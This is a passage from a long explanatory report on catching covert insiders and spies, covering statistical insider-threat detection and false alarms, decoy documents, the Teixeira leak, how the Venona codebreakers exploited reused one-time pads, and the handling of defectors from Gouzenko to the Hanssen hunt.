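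In September 2012 there were 98 such person-days to find. Senator and colleagues report how many of these each detector ranked near the top of its list, and the table compares two of the detectors. The accuracy index is the measure described earlier for the polygraph, here the chance that a detector ranks a planted person-day above an innocent one.

| Detector | Accuracy index | Found in top 50 | Found in top 500 | Found in top 5,000 |
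|---|---|---|---|---|
| General anomaly detector | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Detector for someone leading a group theft | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The general detector has a much better accuracy index but would have been less useful to a small security team. The index depends on the whole ranking, while analysts read only the top of it. To find those 72 person-days, they would have had to review 5,000 entries in a month, or about 250 every working day.

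The second detector was looking for roughly the crime that the other team had planted, an advantage that an organisation cannot count on having. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues tested detectors over eight months and 13 kinds of crime, and found that the best one changed from month to month. Averaging the scores of several detectors came within 10% of the best detector's accuracy index every month, and generally beat detectors built for a specific crime. A follow-up, *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, reports similar results over 16 months.

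The most impressive result concerns two groups of three employees who were supposedly stealing files to start their own firms. The planted actions made up only about 0.5% of each person's activity that month, yet the best detector ranked one person-day from each group 13th and 17th out of about 150,000. An analyst reading that list would have reached both groups within the first 17 entries. However, the researchers identified the best detector only afterwards, so an analyst would not have known which detector's list to read.

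All the planted crimes were over within a month, whereas Ana Montes, the Cuban agent at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for about 16 years. ADAMS is good evidence that monitoring can find a burst of theft in real records, but much weaker evidence that it can find a patient agent who takes a little at a time.

### The cost of false alarms

Consider a research programme with 3,000 staff and 250 working days a year. Its monitoring system flags an innocent person on one day in 1,000, which sounds very accurate. The number of false alarms is:

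3,000 × 250 × 1/1,000 = 750 a year

That is three false alarms every working day. If each takes two hours to check, checking them all will take an analyst 1,500 hours, or about three-quarters of a working year. If false alarms are spread randomly across staff, about 22% of innocent staff, or about 660 people, will trigger at least one during the year.

Now suppose that one employee is a covert agent who misuses his access on ten days a year, and that the system flags half of those days. The analyst receives five real alerts among 755, or one in 151.

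A second signal, like a second screening test, helps most if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose the programme adds one with the same error rates and raises an alert only when both signals fire on the same day.

| Alert rule | False alarms a year | Real alerts a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 750 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Two independent signals | 0.75 | 2.5 | 77% |
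| Two signals that often go wrong together | 75 | 2.5 | 3.2% |

The last row assumes that the second signal also fires on a tenth of the first signal's false alarms. That is more realistic than full independence, since an engineer with a deadline may stay late, open many files and print more than usual on the same day. Combining signals therefore works best when they come from different sources, such as file records and a colleague's report.

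Requiring both signals halves the number of real alerts, but the agent can be caught on any of ten days. If the days are independent, the chance of flagging at least one falls only from 99.9% to 94%. There is only one chance to catch an agent who takes everything in one night.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports this kind of gain on version 4.2 of the CERT data, which it wrongly describes as coming from a real company. Requiring several kinds of evidence, including email and sequences of actions, cut false alarms from about 80 a day to 6. The data covers 1,000 simulated employees, so this is still six times the rate in the example above.

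Organisations can also discard weak signals before they generate any alerts. A signal that is just as common among loyal staff as among spies does not help tell them apart. The insider-threat laboratory at MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, compares patterns of malicious activity with an organisation's ordinary activity to reduce false positives.

### Handling an alert

An analyst first checks whether the record is correct, since faulty sensors and shared computers produce strange logs. The analyst then looks for an ordinary reason, such as a new assignment or covering for a sick colleague. If nothing explains the activity, the analyst looks at the person's earlier alerts and at records from other sources, and decides whether to recommend an inquiry.

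Angdembay notes that Carnegie Mellon's guidance treats detecting an anomaly and inquiring into it as separate stages, and stresses confidentiality and documented procedures. Confidentiality protects the people flagged, most of whom are innocent, and avoids warning a real agent. Written records matter because a single odd event usually has an innocent explanation. If an analyst closes an alert without noting why, whoever handles the next one will see just another isolated odd event.

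### Decoy documents and marked copies

A decoy document is a planted file that nobody needs for their work. It sits where someone searching for secrets might find it, and the system raises an alert when anyone opens it. Because legitimate work seldom leads to the file, false alarms should be rare, and the system does not have to learn each person's normal behaviour.

An alert from a decoy file proves that a particular account opened it, but not who or what was using the account, or why. The employee may have been curious, or an automatic search tool may have opened every file in the folder. A decoy is stronger evidence when investigators give it to one suspect and then find it on its way to a handler, as the FBI tried to do with Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee, in 1949.

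The security office can also give each recipient an individually marked copy of a real document, with small variations in wording or layout, and record who received which version. Two possible wordings in each of 12 places give 2¹², or 4,096, different versions, enough for all 3,000 staff in the example. If a copy turns up in a newspaper, the security office can tell whose it was.

The marks prove which copy leaked, but not that its owner leaked it, since a colleague could have photographed it on the owner's desk. They also help only if the defender sees the leaked text. Marked copies are therefore much better suited to catching leakers than spies, because newspapers publish what they receive and foreign intelligence services keep it secret.

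### How monitoring fails

Young and colleagues point out that malicious insiders also have legitimate work on the same systems, and would attract attention if they stopped doing it. Montes's job gave her good reason to read secret files about Cuba, so a log of her reading would have looked like a diligent analyst's. Measures that apply to everyone are more useful in such cases, such as narrower access or an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time.

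Monitoring also fails when people do not act on what they see. American government agencies have had to guard against insiders since October 2011, when President Obama issued Executive Order 13587. Dark Reading's *Executive order is designed to secure information sharing* links the order to WikiLeaks' release of secret documents the year before. Every agency that uses classified networks must appoint a senior official to oversee information sharing and safeguarding, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance, according to DVIDS's *Obama Announces New Classified Information Safeguards*. Infosecurity Magazine's *White House issues order to plug future WikiLeaks* reports that the order also set up a task force on insider threats under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. Minimum standards issued in November 2012 required agencies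 to monitor what users do on classified networks.

The White House's *Executive Order 13587* was meant to protect secrets without keeping them from the people who needed them. Its opening lines call for classified information to be "shared immediately with authorized users around the world". Jack Teixeira was one of those users, a young airman with a Top Secret clearance who maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. From 2022 he shared classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on the chat service Discord. He had no handler, and the government did not act until the documents had spread across the internet in April 2023.

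His unit had noticed him much earlier, but he kept his access. According to memos that prosecutors filed in court, a colleague saw him taking notes from classified intelligence in September 2022, and his superiors told him to stop. In October a second memo recorded that he might be ignoring an order not to dig into intelligence. In January 2023 another colleague saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. Each incident might have had an innocent explanation, but together they showed a network technician who kept returning to material he did not need, despite his superiors' orders.

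The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that some members of the unit had deliberately not told security officials everything they knew, because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that a full report would probably have ended the leaks several months earlier. The unit also had no controls to monitor print jobs, and staff on the night shift could be alone for hours. It had invited technicians to intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work, which made it harder to tell which information Teixeira had no need to know. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

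Computer records did help once the leak was public. The FBI's affidavit states that logs showed Teixeira opening one of the documents about a day before its contents appeared online, and searching classified reports for the word "leak" on the day newspapers broke the story. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

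## How the Venona decryption worked

Vetting and monitoring start with the employee, whereas interception starts with the messages that a handler sends home about his agents. The best-known case is Venona, an American programme that ran from 1943 to 1980 and produced about 3,000 translations of Soviet telegrams from the 1940s. It gave investigators leads to spies they had never detected, including Klaus Fuchs. The codebreakers succeeded only because the makers of the Soviet cipher, which should have been unbreakable, had printed some of its keys twice.

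Soviet intelligence officers sent their important messages as commercial telegrams, so the US Army could get copies from the telegraph companies. In 1940 the Army placed an officer at one of them, RCA, officially for a course of study but actually to photograph diplomatic telegrams (Benson, 1995). Wartime censors later supplied copies, but hundreds of messages from 1942 are missing, apparently because the Army cut back its own collection and the censors then missed some.

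The telegrams dealt mainly with agents, meetings and instructions. Stolen documents were too bulky to send by telegram, so they went by courier. According to the National Security Agency, which inherited the programme from the Army, Moscow learned from one message that 56 rolls of film were coming from a single agent. The decrypts are therefore a better guide to who the spies were than to everything they stole.

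### A codebook and a one-time pad

A Soviet clerk disguised each message twice, as the American codebreaker Cecil Phillips explains in a note in *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996). The clerk first used a codebook to replace each word or phrase with a four-digit number. A codebook is weak protection on its own, because a common word always produces the same number, and anyone with enough messages can study where each number occurs.

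The clerk therefore added a second layer of encryption with a one-time pad, which is a list of random digits used once and held only by the sender and the receiver. He added the pad digits to the code digits one at a time without carrying, so that 8 plus 5 gave 3. The receiver subtracted the same pad digits without borrowing and looked up the result in his own codebook.

The table shows one group from each of two messages that use the same piece of pad. For simplicity, the code groups have five digits instead of the real four, which makes no difference because the clerk works digit by digit.

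| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Code group | 83412 | 10735 |
| Pad group | 59076 | 59076 |
| Group sent | 32488 | 69701 |

An interceptor who has only the first message learns nothing from 32488. It could stand for 83412 with the pad group 59076, or for 10735 with the pad group 22753. Every possible code group has exactly one pad group that would turn it into 32488. Because the pad is random, all these pad groups are equally likely, and even unlimited computing power could not identify the right one. The protection holds only if the pad is random, secret and never reused.

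Moscow relied heavily on the one-time pad, because a stolen codebook was useless against messages that were also enciphered with a sound pad. In June 1941 Finnish troops captured a partly burned codebook in the Soviet consulate at Petsamo. It belonged to the KGB, as historians usually call the main Soviet intelligence service, whose name changed several times. Moscow knew by the end of that year that the Germans were trying to exploit a captured codebook, but the KGB did not replace its own until late 1943.

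### The duplicated pages

In early 1942 the KGB's cipher centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pad pages and bound them into separate pads, often with different page numbers. Hatch (2022) writes in *Venona* that the clever distribution of the duplicates kept Soviet users from noticing them. A clerk could follow every rule and use each page once, while a clerk in another office used the same digits. NSA's *VENONA* attributes the duplication to the pressure of the German advance on Moscow, which is plausible, but Phillips considered the reason unknown.

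The example shows why a second use matters. Subtracting 69701 from 32488 digit by digit, without borrowing, gives 73787. Subtracting the code group 10735 from the code group 83412 in the same way also gives 73787. If M₁ and M₂ are the two code groups and K is the pad group, then:

(M₁ + K) − (M₂ + K) = M₁ − M₂

Subtracting one cipher group from another enciphered with the same pad group cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the two code groups. Code groups are far from random, because people use some words much more than others.

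The difference does not reveal either group by itself, so the analyst has to guess one of them. Say he guesses that the second message contains 10735, a common group in messages of that kind. Subtracting it from 69701 gives 59076 for the pad, and subtracting the pad from 32488 gives 83412 for the first message. If 83412 also turns up in other messages, the guess was probably right, because a wrong guess would have produced an arbitrary number.

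One such check is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates quickly. If 100 of the 10,000 possible four-digit groups made up a third of a typical message, a correct guess would yield one of these common groups one time in three, and a wrong guess one time in 100. Three correct guesses would all yield common groups about once in 27 tries, and three wrong guesses about once in a million.

Even so, some experts at the time thought two uses of a page were too few to break the cipher. Hatch notes that the Americans had to develop new statistical methods to break it.

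### Finding the matching pages

Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher a few weeks earlier, started the project on 1 February 1943 with an Army lieutenant, Leonard Zubko. They worked at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia, and began by sorting stored telegrams by date and route. Decrypted Japanese messages helped them, because the Japanese General Staff had also been studying Soviet codes and had told its attachés that the first group of a Soviet trade telegram included the number of the pad page.

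The project was suspended after about two months. Phillips remembered hearing that Zubko had become too friendly with the British liaison officer, who shared an office with him and Grabeel but was not supposed to know about the work. Grabeel resumed the project in the spring with another officer, Ferdinand Coudert, and stayed with Venona for most of her career.

The analysts eventually separated the traffic into five systems, one each for the KGB, the GRU (Soviet military intelligence), naval intelligence, diplomats and trade officials. The trade officials sent more than half of all the messages, mostly about American war supplies. These messages had almost no intelligence value, but analysts first broke into the encrypted traffic through them.

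In the autumn of 1943 Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist before the war, found that trade messages had been encrypted with the same pad pages. His colleagues worked out stretches of pad from those messages. The recovered stretches would also decrypt KGB messages if the KGB had received copies of the same pages, but the analysts first had to find which KGB message went with which trade page.

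The KGB made the American codebreakers' work easier on 1 May 1944, when it changed the way its clerks showed where in the pad a message started. Under the new procedure, clerks sent a group from the pad itself without disguising it. Earlier that spring Lauchlin Currie, a White House aide, had apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. Benson and Warner think the tip was too vague to alarm Soviet cipher experts but may have worried their superiors. The KGB may have made the change only to satisfy those superiors.

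The Americans worked this out in November 1944. *VENONA* credits Genevieve Feinstein, while NSA's longer account mainly credits Phillips but also names Feinstein and Lucille Campbell. Phillips had joined the project the day the KGB introduced the change.

An invented example shows how much this helped. With 1,000 KGB messages and 10,000 known trade pages, analysts would have 10 million possible pairs to test. Two unrelated five-digit groups match by chance once in 100,000 times, so comparing the undisguised group with the corresponding group on each trade page would leave about 100 false matches plus the real ones, few enough to test by hand. Analysts at Arlington Hall used the method to find hundreds of KGB pad pages with duplicates in the trade traffic.

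### Rebuilding the codebook

Removing the pad exposed the KGB's code groups, but the analysts did not yet know what these numbers meant. The trade codebook was no use, because each Soviet organisation had its own. By the summer of 1946 the analysts had recovered about 2,000 KGB code groups, half of them doubtful, and knew the meanings of only about 20, according to NSA's *The Venona Breakthrough*.

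Meredith Gardner, a linguist who had taught German and Spanish at the University of Akron, worked out most of the code groups' meanings, though he credited Alice Joys and Marie Meyer with the first few. To find more, he looked for predictable groups, especially punctuation. For example, a group that keeps appearing where sentences should end is probably a full stop, and one that comes just before a figure may mean "number".

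The codebook's numbers followed the alphabetical order of its words, which probably helped as well, because each solved group narrowed down its neighbours. If 2100 means "factory" and 2300 means "film", then 2200 must mean a word that falls between them in the dictionary. The KGB's previous codebook was harder to reconstruct because its numbers did not follow alphabetical order.

Gardner made his first breaks in English text. Clerks had to spell out names and foreign phrases that were not in the codebook. According to Comparitech, a technology website, they marked these passages with code groups meaning "spell" and "endspell". On 31 July 1946 Gardner recovered the scattered letters "D F NSW NOTWI WO" and guessed that they came from "Defense Will Not Win Wars". *VENONA* dates the first message he read to February 1946, but the July date is more convincing because it comes from a history based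 on his own notes.

Arlington Hall then moved him to Bulgarian codes for three months. Within two weeks of his return in November, he had proposed meanings for 86 more groups, and 82 proved correct. About 200 of the book's 10,000 groups then had meanings. On 13 December he solved the system for spelling out words and could read part of a message about the 1944 presidential election. A week later he read a list of scientists working on the atomic bomb.

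In the spring of 1947 Gardner found that someone had been passing secret papers from the Army's General Staff to the KGB. An intelligence officer tracked down the originals and gave him copies, which would have let him check his decrypts against the true text. Within a few years the team had worked out the meanings of more than 8,400 code groups without seeing the codebook.

The older codebook, which the KGB had used until late 1943, took longer to break. Samuel Chew, a codebreaker at NSA, led the break into those messages in 1953 and 1954. The codebreakers did not realise until then that they had held part of the book since 1945, when an American team found a photocopy of the Petsamo codebook in a German archive.

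### How much the codebreakers read

The share of messages the codebreakers could at least partly read depended mostly on how many duplicate pages the clerks happened to use.

| Messages | Share read |
|---|---|
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1942 | 1.8% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1943 | 15% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow, 1945 | 1.5% |
| Naval intelligence, Washington and Moscow, 1943 | about 50% |

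The 1.8% for 1942 is 23 messages out of nearly 1,300. The 1.5% for 1945 is 36 messages, all from March and June, so a spy whom the Washington office mentioned only in April 1945 would have escaped notice. The codebreakers read no KGB or GRU traffic between New York and Moscow from 1939 to 1941.

The 3,000 translations came from an archive of 700,000 stored messages, less than half of one per cent. That figure understates the programme's success, because nobody wanted translations of most of the trade and consular traffic. The work was labour-intensive. In April 1946 Arlington Hall's Russian section had about 270 people, of whom perhaps a third worked on these systems.

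### A partly read message

On 9 February 1944 the KGB's New York office reported to Moscow on a meeting between a new source and a courier. In essence, ANTON tells VIKTOR that GOOSE has met REST. These are cover names, the false names an intelligence service uses for people in its own messages. NOVA Online's *Read Venona Intercepts* identifies ANTON as Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran atomic espionage from New York, and VIKTOR as Pavel Fitin, the head of KGB foreign intelligence. GOOSE was the courier, Harry Gold, and REST was the source, Fuchs, then working with a Manhattan Project team in New York.

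Even to a reader who did not know the names, the cable suggests that REST had information about both methods the project was studying for separating uranium isotopes. This gave investigators a starting point, and they had identified Fuchs as REST by the summer of 1949.

Many translations also contain gaps. NSA labels a gap "unrecovered" if the analysts could in theory have worked out the passage but did not have enough text, and "unrecoverable" if the Soviets had used the pad properly there, which made the passage impossible to read by analysis. A pad page held 60 groups of five digits, enough for 75 four-digit code groups. A long message therefore ran across several pages, and the analysts might be unable to read the parts enciphered with pages that had no duplicate.

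The list of atomic scientists in a message of 2 December 1944 shows how gaps in a decrypted message could hinder an investigation. The beginning of the message is unrecoverable. The readable part starts with a list of 17 scientists "who are working on the problem", but the name of the person who supplied it is lost. Some of the scientists' names are also garbled. "John Newman" is presumably the mathematician John von Neumann, and "Werner Eisenberg" looks like Werner Heisenberg, who was working for Germany.

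Gaps in a decrypted message could also lead codebreakers to misread it. In 1948 Gardner translated a message of May 1944 as a description of ANTENNA, later identified as Julius Rosenberg, but he could not yet read its first 24 groups. The team recovered them in 1950 and found that the message was Rosenberg's description of a friend, Al Sarant, whom he recruited. Anyone using the 1948 translation to look for ANTENNA would have been looking for someone who matched Sarant.

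The messages contain hundreds of cover names. Several hundred people in the United States appear as supposed agents or contacts of the KGB and GRU, and *VENONA* reports that over 200 people were identified in connection with the two services. Most of the unidentified cover names in the New York KGB traffic occur three times or fewer, which leaves little evidence for identifying them. The KGB also changed cover names and sometimes reused them. BUMBLEBEE, for example, was a cover name for both the Los Alamos machinist David Greenglass and the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann, and one translation identified it as Greenglass in a message where it meant Lippmann.

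Having a cover name did not make someone a spy, and even President Roosevelt had one, KAPITAN. Benson's history opens with a warning that a name in the traffic is not certain proof of secret work for the Soviet services, and that the loyalty of some of the public figures named was never in doubt. An officer writing to headquarters also has reason to exaggerate his success, and may describe a talkative acquaintance as a source. A decrypt is still a much stronger lead to a covert agent than an odd pattern of printing, because people who knew who their agents were wrote the original message.

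### Years of delay

Almost all the messages were years old by the time the codebreakers read them. In 1946 Gardner was reading messages from 1944, and the team was still producing new translations of wartime messages in 1980. The one important exception was the traffic between Moscow and Canberra. The KGB kept using duplicate pages on that circuit until June 1948, so the codebreakers read some of its messages soon after they were sent.

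Secrecy added to the delay. Gardner read the list of scientists in December 1946, but Army intelligence did not tell the FBI about the decrypts until late summer 1947. The FBI agent Robert Lamphere began working regularly with Gardner only in October 1948, and the CIA joined even later. Fuchs had been in contact with Soviet intelligence since 1941, so he had been spying for most of a decade by the time investigators identified him as REST in the summer of 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that same summer.

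Other systems took even longer to break. In 1952 the linguist and codebreaker Charles Condray built on theoretical work by the mathematician Richard Leibler to propose a way of attacking messages whose openings were unknown. A computer version of his method found reused pad in GRU messages. A British team did not break into the naval intelligence messages until 1957, fourteen years after the Soviets had sent most of the ones the team could read.

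### Weisband and Philby

Venona was itself exposed to insider espionage. William Weisband, a native Russian speaker who had reportedly been a KGB agent since 1934, spent about five years in Arlington Hall's Russian section before his arrest in 1950. He appears in the Venona messages under the cover name ZVENO. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, was posted to Washington from 1949 to 1951. He visited Arlington Hall to discuss Venona and received summaries of the translations as part of his job.

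It is not clear when Moscow first learned of the flaw. The Department of Energy dates Moscow's knowledge of the programme to Philby's reports in 1949, but Weisband could have warned Moscow earlier. Phillips, in his note for Benson and Warner, wrote that he believed Moscow learned of the flaw through Philby and Weisband, but he did not know how or when.

Learning of the decryption did little to help Moscow protect its old telegrams. The Americans had already copied them, and Soviet clerks had used up most of the duplicate pages by the late 1940s. But Moscow could still warn people who were in danger. In 1951 Donald Maclean, a British diplomat whose messages the codebreakers had been reading, fled to Moscow with his fellow spy Guy Burgess.

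The greater loss was access to current Soviet military systems, several of which the Americans had broken fairly quickly after the war but could then no longer read. Benson attributes this loss to probable espionage inside the codebreaking organisation. The Army had hidden its Soviet work from the British during the war and kept Venona from the CIA for years, but these restrictions did not protect against a spy working in the relevant section.

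### What interception can still yield

Interceptors today can seldom expect a mistake on this scale, because software generates fresh keys automatically. Outsiders cannot read messages protected by a good, properly configured modern cipher. But encryption still leaves some things exposed, and Venona provides early examples.

The codebreakers never read the New York messages of 1940, but they could learn from counting them. The GRU sent an estimated 992 telegrams to Moscow that year and the KGB only 335, which suggests that the GRU was then the more active service in the United States. In 1941 the KGB sent more. The KGB's Washington office sent nothing until late 1943, after Vassili Zarubin had moved there from New York. This timing is one of the signs that he was the senior KGB officer in the country.

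Someone who intercepts an encrypted message can often still see when it was sent, how large it was and which computers exchanged it. A large transfer to an unfamiliar address at night may justify an inquiry even if nobody can decrypt it, though a scheduled backup can look much the same.

Investigators can also seize a device. The captured codebook from Petsamo was no help for more than a decade because the one-time pad still protected the messages. A phone or laptop can be much more useful, since its owner has to read messages on it and it may hold them in readable form. Investigators have to know whose device to seize, so this is usually a way to confirm a suspicion rather than find an unknown agent.

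Similar mistakes still happen. Many modern ciphers hide a message with a stream of random-looking bits, generated from a secret key and a number that should never be used twice with that key. If a faulty program reuses the number, both messages share a stream, and an interceptor can cancel it out as the Americans cancelled out the pad.

The KGB also made mistakes that had nothing to do with mathematics. For example, it gave Boris Moros, a Hollywood producer who worked for it, the cover name FROST, which is *moroz* in Russian. Anyone who had broken both layers of encryption could have guessed his identity from a list of suspects.

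A private research organisation is unlikely to intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages itself, so it depends on its government to pass on such leads. But it controls its own computers, so it can record what an employee copies before the material is encrypted.

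## Defectors, double agents and offers to sell secrets

Even if a covert agent hides his spying from his employer, people in the intelligence service that runs him know about it. Officers pay him and file what he delivers, and clerks encipher the reports about him, so any of them could expose him. The Venona codebreakers had to piece together some of this knowledge from old telegrams, but a defector, who leaves his own service for the other side, can disclose it directly.

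After the FBI agent Robert Hanssen was exposed as a Russian spy, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), urged the bureau to put more effort into recruiting hostile intelligence officers who were likely to know about spies in American agencies. The spies these sources might expose can also betray them. In 1985 the FBI's most important Soviet sources were two KGB officers, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames gave their names to the KGB in June, Hanssen confirmed them in October, and the Soviet Union executed both KGB officers.

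### Testing a source

Someone who offers to expose a spy may be right, mistaken or inventing a story for money or asylum. They may also be a double agent, who pretends to work for one side while serving the other. A hostile intelligence service can send a false defector to protect its real agents or to make investigators suspect loyal staff.

Investigators usually begin by checking details that an impostor would be unlikely to know, such as the date of a secret meeting already in their files. They also ask how the source learned each fact, because a clerk who enciphered a telegram is a better witness to it than one who only heard about it. The source's motive matters too, because someone selling information has a reason to exaggerate it, though it may still be true. The best evidence is confirmation that neither the source nor his intelligence service could have influenced.

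The questioners also have to avoid revealing what they suspect. A source who works it out can repeat it back to them, and they may mistake this for confirmation. Hanssen once disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was questioning. The Inspector General recommended limiting what the FBI tells defectors and recruited officers, including about current espionage investigations.

Correct details are less reassuring than they seem. Suppose investigators think a new source has a 50% chance of being genuine, a 40% chance of being a fabricator and a 10% chance of being a plant. Suppose also that a genuine source or a plant would get the details right 90% of the time, and a fabricator 5% of the time. If the details turn out to be right, the probabilities become:

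| Kind of source | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 50% | 80% |
| Fabricator | 40% | 4% |
| Plant | 10% | 16% |

Confirming that a source's information is true almost rules out a fabricator but makes a plant more likely, because a hostile service can supply true facts. The CIA came to believe this had happened with a Chinese document on American warheads that it received in 1995. A better test for a plant is how much the information harms the other side. A service may give up a minor agent, or one already under suspicion, to make a plant believable, but it has little reason to sacrifice a productive one.

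### Igor Gouzenko and Alan Nunn May

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with embassy papers that revealed a GRU agent, cover-named ALEK, in the atomic bomb project. The agent was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal Laboratory since 1943.

Time's *Alek Goes Free* reports that Soviet intelligence already had Alan Nunn May on file as a secret member of the Communist Party, and ordered its man in Ottawa, Colonel Nikolai Zabotin, to contact him through a Canadian party organiser. According to the Nuclear Museum, Nunn May handed over small samples of uranium 233 and 235 and borrowed library reports for copying. He also told the Soviet Union about reactors, the first atomic test and the amounts of nuclear material at two American plants. According to *Alan Nunn May*, an online biography, he was paid two bottles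 of whisky and at least 700 Canadian dollars, and said he had burnt the money.

Gouzenko was an unusually good source because his job explained how he knew what he knew, and investigators could examine the papers. He also knew that the GRU had arranged to meet Nunn May near the British Museum after his return to London, which investigators could check. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, put Nunn May under surveillance, but he did not go to the meeting. *May, Allan Nunn* (2010), another short biography, adds that an MI5 agent posed as his Soviet contact and failed to trap him.

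The missed meeting was only weak evidence of innocence, because Moscow knew that Gouzenko had defected and could work out which telegrams he had seen. Kim Philby, the Soviet agent in British intelligence, may also have passed on what Gouzenko was saying, a possibility that Coldspur's *On Philby, Gouzenko, and ELLI* examines. A defection nearly always warns the other side, so investigators have little time to use the defector's leads. Nunn May confessed when investigators confronted him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 1946. According to The National Archives, he never named anyone else or explained how the GRU had recruited him.

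Gouzenko also reported a spy inside British intelligence with the cover name ELLI. He was repeating what a colleague in Moscow had told him and had no papers to support it. He may have been as honest about ELLI as about ALEK, but he knew much less. Coldspur, a website on intelligence history, dates ELLI's spying to 1942 or 1943. The journalist Chapman Pincher spent much of his later career trying to prove that ELLI was Roger Hollis, the MI5 officer who went to North America to co-ordinate the Nunn May case and later led the service, and writers have argued about it for decades.

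### Anatoliy Golitsyn and James Angleton

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected in Finland in December 1961. Some of his information was good and helped the French catch Georges Pâques, an official who was giving NATO documents to Moscow. But Golitsyn also said that the KGB had an agent inside the CIA. He knew only the agent's cover name, SASHA, and a few details, including a surname beginning with K and past service in Germany. He warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him.

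James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed Golitsyn and let him study the agency's files to look for the agent. This made Golitsyn unreliable as a witness, because nobody could then easily tell what he had brought from Moscow and what he had learned from the CIA. Anyone who searches enough careers for suspicious coincidences will also find some, whether or not there is a spy.

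Golitsyn's warning about false defectors made his theory almost impossible to disprove, because any defector who contradicted it could be treated as a plant and therefore as further evidence for it. In 1964 another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected and contradicted parts of the theory. Angleton and other CIA officers took this as a sign that Nosenko was a plant. The CIA held him without trial for more than three years, much of it in solitary confinement, before clearing him.

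The hunt also harmed the agency's own staff. Peter Karlow, a CIA officer who had served in Germany and whose surname began with K, lost his job in 1963, and the government compensated him many years later. In Smithsonian Magazine's *When the FBI Spent Decades Hunting for a Soviet Spy*, retired FBI agent David Major said that the hunt had paralysed the CIA's Soviet operations and destroyed or damaged the careers of as many as 50 loyal officers by 1974, when the agency dismissed Angleton. The hunters found no KGB agent among the CIA's staff officers. SASHA was probably Igor Orlov, an émigré who had worked for the CIA in Germany on contract, although the government never charged him.

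Golitsyn was probably a genuine defector who claimed more than he knew, so the damage could have happened without a Soviet plot. The paralysis may have done as much harm as the accusations, because an agency that treats new sources as plants turns away the people who could tell it whether it has a spy.

The FBI had its own search for a Soviet spy on its staff, known as UNSUB Dick ("unsub" is short for "unknown subject"). Smithsonian Magazine reports that the search cast suspicion on hundreds of agents over three decades. The bureau had some reason to look, as an internal study in the late 1980s concluded that two spies had been inside the FBI before 1964. That study did not cover the period when Hanssen was active.

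### Brian Kelley and Robert Hanssen

In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and the FBI lost nearly every important human source they had against the Soviet Union. Ames's arrest in 1994 explained many of the losses. But the FBI had reports of another agent, supposedly even more damaging, and decided early on that he worked for the CIA.

Its suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had uncovered evidence against Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow. Someone had warned the Russians about the Bloch investigation before the FBI could catch him in the act. Kelley told CBS News for *To Catch A Spy* that only about seven people at the CIA had known of the investigation, and that investigators had ruled out everyone else. This reasoning worked only if the leak had come from the CIA. The FBI was also investigating Bloch, and Hanssen had betrayed that investigation.

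The FBI searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and tested him several times. The table is based on the CBS News account, which relies heavily on Kelley, his lawyer and unnamed members of the team.

| What the FBI did | What it learned | How investigators explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave him a polygraph under a pretext | He passed | He could beat the test |
| Sent a man posing as a Russian officer to offer him an escape | He reported the visit the next day | He had seen through the trick |
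| Found a marked map of a local park in his home | The marks were his jogging routes | They were places for leaving documents |
| Obtained a recording of the spy's voice | It was someone else's voice | He had used an intermediary |

Kelley's polygraph pass and his prompt report of the Russian visitor should have made the team less confident that he was a spy. Under the looser polygraph threshold in the National Research Council's example, 20% of spies and 84% of innocent people pass. If an innocent officer would report the visitor 80% of the time and a spy 20% of the time, the two results together would reduce the chance that Kelley was a spy from, say, 50% to about 6%. The reporting rates are guesses, and a skilled spy might do better on both tests, but a pass and a prompt report could hardly make guilt more likely.

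The Inspector General, whose public summary does not name Kelley, considered him an understandable first suspect given what the FBI knew at the time. The error lasted because the squad became committed to Kelley as the suspect. Its members thought an objective, scientific process had identified him, and some of his behaviour did look suspicious. The CIA's team was a junior partner and could not provide an effective check. Several senior FBI managers doubted he was the right man but deferred to the squad. The bureau then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that expressed no doubt and left out weaknesses in the evidence.

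The FBI also never opened a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during this search, despite information suggesting that the spy might work there. Part of the problem dated from 1987, when a task force tried to find out who in the bureau knew about Motorin and Martynov, but the records were too poor to produce a list. The task force investigated nobody, then reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. In 1993 a joint FBI-CIA team listed 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations, including Ames, but made no comparable list for the FBI.

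The FBI received leads to Hanssen in the meantime. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash, but the supervisor dismissed it. In 1993 Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage, said he was an FBI agent and gave the false name he had used with the KGB. The officer refused his package, and Russia, apparently suspecting an American trick, complained to the US government. The FBI investigated but failed to identify him. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent caught spying in 1996, suggested that his questioners look at Hanssen.

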